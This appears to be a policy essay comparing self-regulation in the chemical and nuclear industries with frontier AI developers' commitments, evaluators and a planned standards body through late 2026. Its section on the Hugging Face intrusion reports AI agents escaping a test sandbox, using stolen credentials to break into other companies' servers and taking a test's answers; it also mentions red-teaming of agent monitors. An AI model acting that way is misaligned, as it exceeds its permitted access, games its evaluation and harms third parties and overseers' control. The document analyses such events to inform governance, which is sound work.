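A company can sign a code of practice quickly, but following it may take years and cost millions. If outsiders can't tell which signatories follow the code, all of them get the same credit for it. The American chemical industry's scheme relied on its members' honesty, and they reduced pollution more slowly than companies outside it. American nuclear power companies inspected each other's plants, with a regulator to back up the inspections, and their reactors became much more reliable, although the inspections may explain only part of the improvement. AI developers started with an approach close to the chemical companies'. Two of them have begun to let inspectors work inside the company, but only since autumn 2026.

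### Who joins when nobody checks

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how self-regulation can fail without checks. Poor performers may join to hide among better companies (adverse selection), and members may adopt the code on paper without doing the work (moral hazard). Membership can also protect a careless company after an accident, because its lawyers can argue that it followed common practice.

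Suppose the reputation that comes with membership is worth $12 million to a company, and following the code costs $10 million. A member that follows the code gains $2 million, while one that ignores it gains the full $12 million. Now suppose inspectors have a probability *s* of catching a member that ignores the code, and getting caught costs the company *F*. Ignoring the code is then worth $12 million − *sF* on average. If *s* is 20% and *F* is $30 million, that is $6 million, so ignoring the code still pays better. If *s* is 50%, it is minus $3 million, and the company follows the code.

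Because *s* and *F* are multiplied, enforcement has no effect unless the body both inspects its members and penalizes those that fail. Strict enforcement can also drive companies away. A company that values the reputation at only $6 million would lose $4 million by joining and complying, so it would stay out. A voluntary body that starts to enforce its rules may lose the members that most need those rules, unless leaving is also expensive.

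King and Lenox describe how a code might work even if the body behind it cannot fine members or use any other formal power. Executives may be embarrassed when their peers see their company's poor results, staff may come to share the code's values, and members may learn methods at meetings that would save them money even without the code. Many scholars thought this would be enough, and the chemical industry provided a test of that view.

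### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, observed that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

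Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one.

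American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They found no sign that the programme had made members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than other companies. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that each company has too little reason to prevent its own poor conduct because much of the harm falls on the whole industry.

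King and Lenox's comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that companies with stubborn pollution problems may have been more likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, two economists who studied the programme's effect on accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, also addressed this selection problem for pollution. They followed 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of company that joined, they used facts that existed before anyone could choose to join, such as whether a company already belonged to the association. On average, membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

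Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members had lost roughly four years of normal progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, the increase in air pollution relative to output was only 7% to 9%, and it appeared in only some versions of the calculation. But neither the draft nor the later version found that the programme had reduced pollution. One plausible reason is that membership made companies look alike, so neighbours and campaigners put less pressure on the worst polluters.

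In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's published results, however, membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. They put the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its staff, whereas pollution mostly harms other people, so a company has good reason to adopt a safer method once it hears of one. The fall in accidents is the best evidence that Responsible Care did some good, and it fits King and Lenox's suggestion that a forum can spread practices that already pay for themselves.

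The association later tightened the programme. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. If the report is right, an unflattering comparison by outsiders helped bring about improvements that the members' own meetings had not.

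From 2005, members had to get certificates from outside auditors. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' plants still polluted more than others, and that certification had no detectable effect on how quickly their emissions fell relative to other plants'. In the earlier example's terms, certification raised *s* but may have had little effect on *F*. An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without checking whether it pollutes less.

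The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports that auditors visit nearly 1,200 member facilities. According to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, with 14% more facilities reporting. The publication gives no figures for companies outside the programme, so readers can't tell whether members did better than non-members.

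### Inspectors from other nuclear companies

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors feared that one more accident could close them all. Before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees wrote about the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

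Roughly every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes some employees of other power companies. They watch operators, question managers and give the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. All the companies' chief executives then hear the ratings at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant scores badly has to face other executives who know that an accident there could end their own business.

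A poor rating also costs a company money, because the insurer that the companies jointly own takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer requires membership of the institute, so leaving would be very expensive, which deters members from quitting to avoid complying.

The institute can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice chosen to show the commission its own assessment, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure failed there on its own but helped to decide what happened once the commission had acted. The institute criticised the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been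 sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company a severe criticism of its senior management, and the two top executives left.

American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong, but by the late 1990s the average was below one. Total output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% by 2002.

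It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. Since every company joined, there are no outsiders to compare members with, and the ratings are secret, so researchers can't easily check whether plants improved after a bad one. After Three Mile Island the commission also demanded better training, equipment and emergency plans. Operators gained experience, and when states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, each day of unplanned shutdown became more costly. The institute's inspections also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither the institute nor the commission had noticed in time. Only a thin steel lining was left to hold in the pressure.

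The institute probably deserves a substantial part of the credit, mainly because Rees traced its influence from inspections to ratings to changes at particular plants. There is little reason to think it would have done as well without the commission. It also had the advantage that most power companies, unlike AI developers, served separate regions and did not compete for customers. An engineer could therefore tell another company how to run its reactor better without helping a competitor.

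### How AI developers score

The Frontier Model Forum has no inspectors. Most of what outsiders know about whether developers keep their promises comes from academics and campaigners who score what the companies publish.

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft, and nine more companies later made the same promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the promises down into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

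These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, so a company that protects its models well but has good reasons not to say how may score low. One of the eight promises was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety practices, and four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later. The Forum was partly a way of keeping a promise to a government, which makes it harder to credit the Forum when its members keep other promises from the same list.

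A safety framework can bind a company only if someone could tell when the company broke it. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it is hard to break a promise only to consider a pause. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive with a role like that of a chief risk officer.

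A third assessment, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers, most of them at American universities, gathered information on the other six. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

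The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the index added new indicators and companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. But most companies in both editions also scored lower: Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum and ended up in the middle of the ranking, so membership has not made them unusually open. IBM, which is not a member, came first with 95. Wan and colleagues suspect that the five want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

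The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | In the Frontier Model Forum |
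|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

The Forum's members took the first four places, as one would expect given its entry rules. Since the previous edition, one member had improved, one had got worse and two had kept their grades. Of the four non-members with an earlier grade, three had got worse and none had improved. This pattern is consistent with membership helping companies maintain their standards, but it is at most a reason to keep measuring. It covers only eight companies over half a year, all the members had joined long before, and the institute added two indicators between the editions. The graders also relied on their own judgement,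 and the institute campaigns for stricter rules.

OpenAI's results show why no single score is enough. It kept its promises to the White House better than any other company, but got a C from the institute's experts and lost 14 points for transparency. A company can keep most of its promises and still do badly on other measures if those promises require little.

### Promises that companies rewrote

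A developer that finds a commitment too burdensome can publish a new version instead of breaking it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

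Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge in February 2026 drew the most attention. The company instead promised to publish its safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks. A board member described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

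Kaplan's reason is the one the assurance game predicts. Anthropic had hoped that others would follow its example, but by 2026 it no longer expected them to. By then the Forum had existed for two and a half years, and the other main developers had been members for all or most of that time. If such a body is meant to convince each member that the others will be careful, the Forum had not convinced Anthropic.

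In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to define the fourth level before its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined the fourth level in the detail it promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had recorded the removal of the promise in a marked-up document on its website, but not in the main list of changes.

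Some revisions are reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew which tests would be useful. Stelling and colleagues object mainly that companies often don't explain their changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a commitment has been improved or weakened. A forum could ask its members to announce and explain any weakened commitment some months before it takes effect. Rivals that had matched the old commitment would then have time to object or adjust. The Frontier Model Forum has announced no such rule, and all four companies that weakened their pledges were still members when its director testified to Congress in June 2026.

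### Evaluators inside the companies

Scores based on published documents can't show what happens inside a company. Outside evaluators have tested models for years, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

Even short visits have been useful. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had also found new weaknesses.

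An accident led companies to give outsiders more access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigate. They had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a person's. On September 12 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise.

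Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require cuts in narrow categories, but METR may tell the public if it considers a cut unjustified. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

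Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and has no power to order the company to do anything. In the earlier example's terms, METR has raised *s* considerably, while *F* is whatever harm a critical report would do to Anthropic through damage to its reputation, lost sales or new laws.

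METR works with several rival developers, which creates a risk of leaks. METR staff inside Anthropic therefore can't share what they learn with colleagues who work with the company on other projects. METR reported two security incidents in 2026 but believes no sensitive information was lost in either.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord it had signed with the White House. The blogger thezvi collected the published terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

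| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can talk to |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
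| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

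Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual researchers. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

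On whether companies keep their promises, thezvi raised the most important objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They give useful information about how models behave and how good the tests are, but a company could get four favourable reports and still be ignoring parts of its safety framework.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

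Inspectors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

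OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what they described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

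The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. An engineer who sees colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR has reason to say less to the next evaluator, especially if the rules on what they may share are unclear. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni was also working across companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, the aim of the joint paper that he and Korbak had led. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed in advance and the same at every developer, would protect both the employee and the company's secrets, and a forum is well placed to draft them.

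### What the nuclear institute had that the others lacked

| Feature | Responsible Care | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then outside auditors from 2005 | Expert teams about every two years | Evaluators inside two companies, on different terms |
| Comparison among peers | Informal pressure at meetings | Every chief executive hears every plant's rating | Public scores, based largely on what companies disclose |
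| Cost of failing or leaving | Expulsion possible, but unused in the 1990s | Higher premiums, or loss of insurance | Bad publicity |
| Regulator behind it | No formal link | One that can close a plant | Some legal duties, but no agency that routinely inspects developers |

Inspection alone doesn't seem to be enough, since outside certification made little measurable difference to pollution by members of Responsible Care. The threat of expulsion matters only if membership is worth a lot. The nuclear institute could rely on it because a company without insurance would struggle to run a reactor, whereas a developer that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling its models. Peach Bottom suggests that even expert inspection and pressure from other executives can fail until a regulator steps in. In the Tuck School of Business article, King similarly concludes that effective self-regulation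 programmes draw on outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially.

One successful case can't show which of its features mattered most, especially since its members barely competed with each other. But according to the theory and both histories, checks and consequences work only together. AI developers have made more progress on checks than on consequences. The self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could add consequences if it has the power to punish its members and they can't easily leave.

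The comparison among peers would be the easiest feature to copy, and it needs no new law. An evaluator such as METR could rate all six members of the Forum against their own safety frameworks, using the same scale for each, and present the ratings to the six chief executives together. The ratings could stay confidential, as they do in the nuclear industry. First, the other four members would have to admit evaluators too, and OpenAI would have to let its evaluators check whether it keeps its commitments.

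## Accidents and the threat of regulation

American nuclear companies founded their inspection institute within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, and the Frontier Model Forum appeared five days after companies promised the White House that they would set up or join such a forum. Accidents and governments may be what makes competitors cooperate, while forums only give them a place to do it. Within a few months in 2026, AI developers faced a serious accident, sudden government restrictions and the prospect of new laws. The order of events suggests that this pressure had more influence than the Forum on when developers acted. It is harder to explain why some companies responded and others didn't.

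### What each explanation predicts

An accident can lead competitors to cooperate by convincing them that the danger is greater than they thought. In the pacing model, companies slow down only above a certain level of danger. An accident may also make a strict law more likely, which gives companies a reason to show that they can govern themselves.

An accident that makes a strict law more likely can make an industry body worth funding, even if the companies trust each other no more than before. Suppose the law would cost each of three companies $400 million a year, and a credible industry body would cost $75 million a year, or $25 million each. If Congress has a 5% chance of passing the law and the body would lower that to 3%, it would save each company an average of $8 million a year, which is less than the company's share of the bill. If an accident raises the chance to 30% and the body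 would lower it to 20%, the average saving is $40 million, which is more than each company's share.

The threat of a law does not remove the collective action problem, because a company that stays out of the body saves the same $40 million as the members and pays nothing. If one of the three companies leaves, the other two each pay $37.5 million, still less than they save, so they continue without it. Outside pressure can therefore produce a body that only some companies support.

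| | If accidents and law drive cooperation | If forums drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Bursts soon after an accident or a government threat, fading as the threat passes | Steady growth as members get to know each other |
| Who takes part | The companies most exposed to the threat, whether or not they belong to a forum | Members before outsiders |
| Content | Resembles the rules that governments are considering | Builds on the forum's earlier work |

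Both explanations could be partly right. If a forum shortens the delay between an accident and the response, its members should respond to the same accident faster than non-members.

### The June order and Hassabis's proposal

The pressure began in the spring. On April 7, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had learned by itself to attack common programs through flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost twenty years, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order whose aims included hardening computer systems and protecting American technology from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order lets officials vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that participation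 is voluntary. A draft had allowed 90 days, and PPC Land reported that Trump delayed signing that version after the industry objected.

The government kept the details of this review confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish them.

In the same month, the government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, which may have worried developers more than a voluntary review would. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in early July, after testing with the Commerce Department.

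On July 14 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that oversees American brokers. As described by Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, it would work as follows:

- The body sets benchmark scores that define a frontier model and updates them regularly.
- Developers share such models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
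- The tests cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that an AI agent is deceiving people or getting around its safeguards.
- Developers help to design the early tests. Later the body builds secret ones, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
- Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
- If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown.

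The industry would provide most of the proposed watchdog's funding, and independent experts would hold a majority on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The proposal looks a lot like the June order, with a voluntary review of about a month, and Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". But he had already spent months briefing the administration, the leaders of rival laboratories and European officials, so he must have started before the crackdown. The government's actions probably explain the proposal's warm reception better than its origin. OpenAI disclosed the year's most serious accident a week after Hassabis published, so that accident can't have prompted him.

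The reception was unusually warm for a proposal from a competitor. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the proposal's supporters. Altman called it thoughtful, and Musk considered it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA.

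By then, the heads of three leading developers had asked for regulation in writing, though they disagreed about who should be in charge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, like the one that oversees aviation. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

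The companies asked for a law, so a wish to prevent one can't fully explain how they responded to outside pressure. A developer that already spends heavily on safety is at less of a disadvantage against careless rivals if they must all pass the same tests. Fixed rules would also protect it from another overnight freeze. Government pressure may therefore have worked as much because it was unpredictable as because it was strict.

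### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test by using a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers and take the answers to the test. The agents also broke into Modal Labs.

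Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion without help and reported it to the police. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until days later. Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so it could not use the Forum's confidential exchange to ask the leading developers directly whether one of them was responsible.

Altman said the intrusion had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. OpenAI also deactivated the research system and restricted researchers' access to it. The pause was a form of restraint that followed directly from an accident, but OpenAI decided on it alone, so it was not cooperation. Altman's account also gave rivals no way to verify the pause.

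A week after the disclosure, on July 28, staff of competing developers published a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the automation of AI research, in case that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The 1,224 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

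Some evidence suggests that work on the letter began before the intrusion, although the letter's date suggests that the intrusion caused it. On June 4, Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a pause, after reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. The letter is about AI systems that automate AI research and doesn't mention the intrusion. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and rivals would probably have needed more than a week to agree on a text and collect over 1,200 names. The intrusion may have persuaded more people to sign a letter that others were already preparing.

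The accident alone does not easily explain the pattern of signatures either. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count that compared each company's signatures with the number of employees LinkedIn showed for it.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and Google AI staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

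Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, even though the accident happened at OpenAI, which suggests that the accident wasn't the main reason for signing. Signing was easier at a company whose chief executive had signed, and Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about the risks. Forum membership can't explain the difference, because all three companies belong. Staff's existing concern about the risks seems to have mattered more than the accident or the Forum.

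### Amodei's essay and its opponents

The clearest evidence that the accident changed a company's policy is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on September 12. Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had seen milder incidents, and he thought every developer should act as if the intrusion had happened to it.

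Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators permanent access, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally those countries' governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government help, partly for legal reasons. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from the weak models of the time. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

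ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduced posts by Hassabis, Altman and Musk backing the essay on the day it appeared. Musk responded as quickly as the other two, although their companies belonged to the Forum and his did not. Meta belongs to the Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company is also outside the Forum, told a conference that safety was an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. Posting takes little effort, so Musk's speed doesn't prove much, but the Forum's members did not respond as a group.

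Governments were less receptive. The Straits Times reported that Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. So the main threat of regulation in September came from outside the White House.

Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has more to gain from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Meta's opposition fits that pattern, but Musk's support doesn't, unless he expected the proposal to have no effect.

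### The planned standards authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have worked since July on turning Hassabis's proposal into an organisation. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The fullest public account is by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary in Chinese of The Information's reporting from September 24. It lists four main functions:

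- supporting tests by outsiders before a developer releases a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- accrediting independent auditors

The third and fourth would address loosely worded safety frameworks and companies choosing their own evaluators. Accreditation could give auditors a common standard, though it would help less if a company could still dismiss an auditor it disliked.

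The working group has considered candidates with government experience from both parties, including Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led science policy under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, is a possible scientific adviser. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list. These candidates could win over the government, which suggests that the companies still want its approval even though they are going ahead without it.

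Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it and the draft stalled. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) likewise reported that the order had too little support inside the administration.

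The companies continued after the draft stalled, which suggests that fear of a federal regulator was not their only motive. But they were still under outside pressure. The intrusion had happened two months earlier, states were passing laws and the White House had asked for an industry agreement. The companies may also have expected federal regulation to return after the November elections.

Important parts of the plan are still undecided.

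| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Will it test models itself? | The working group is divided on how much to add to the government's tests |
| Who must submit models? | Meta and many open-source developers are not expected in the first round, but could qualify later |
| Who can join? | Not settled |
| What happens to a company that fails? | No enforcement powers announced |

The government's testing centre is weak, which strengthens the case for a new body. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing research.

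SAFA would be funded like FINRA but would lack the features that give FINRA its power. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Even so, Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thought its fines (*F* in the earlier inspection example) were too low. Some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. SLCG, a consulting firm, also found that FINRA labeled no firms high-risk in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve the label. A voluntary body without a supervisor would probably find it even harder to punish the companies that fund it.

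In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" means. They would also tie each company's funding to guaranteed access to its models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that leaving would be harder and the company could not quietly withdraw either. They also worry that nobody yet knows how to measure a frontier model's safety reliably, so they want early results treated as provisional.

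SAFA does not appear to have opened. Claims that it had launched circulated in October, but none of the three companies seems to have announced a launch, and the detailed reports from September describe only a plan to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that uses the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. They agreed to four layers of control, set out by Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026):

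1. Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

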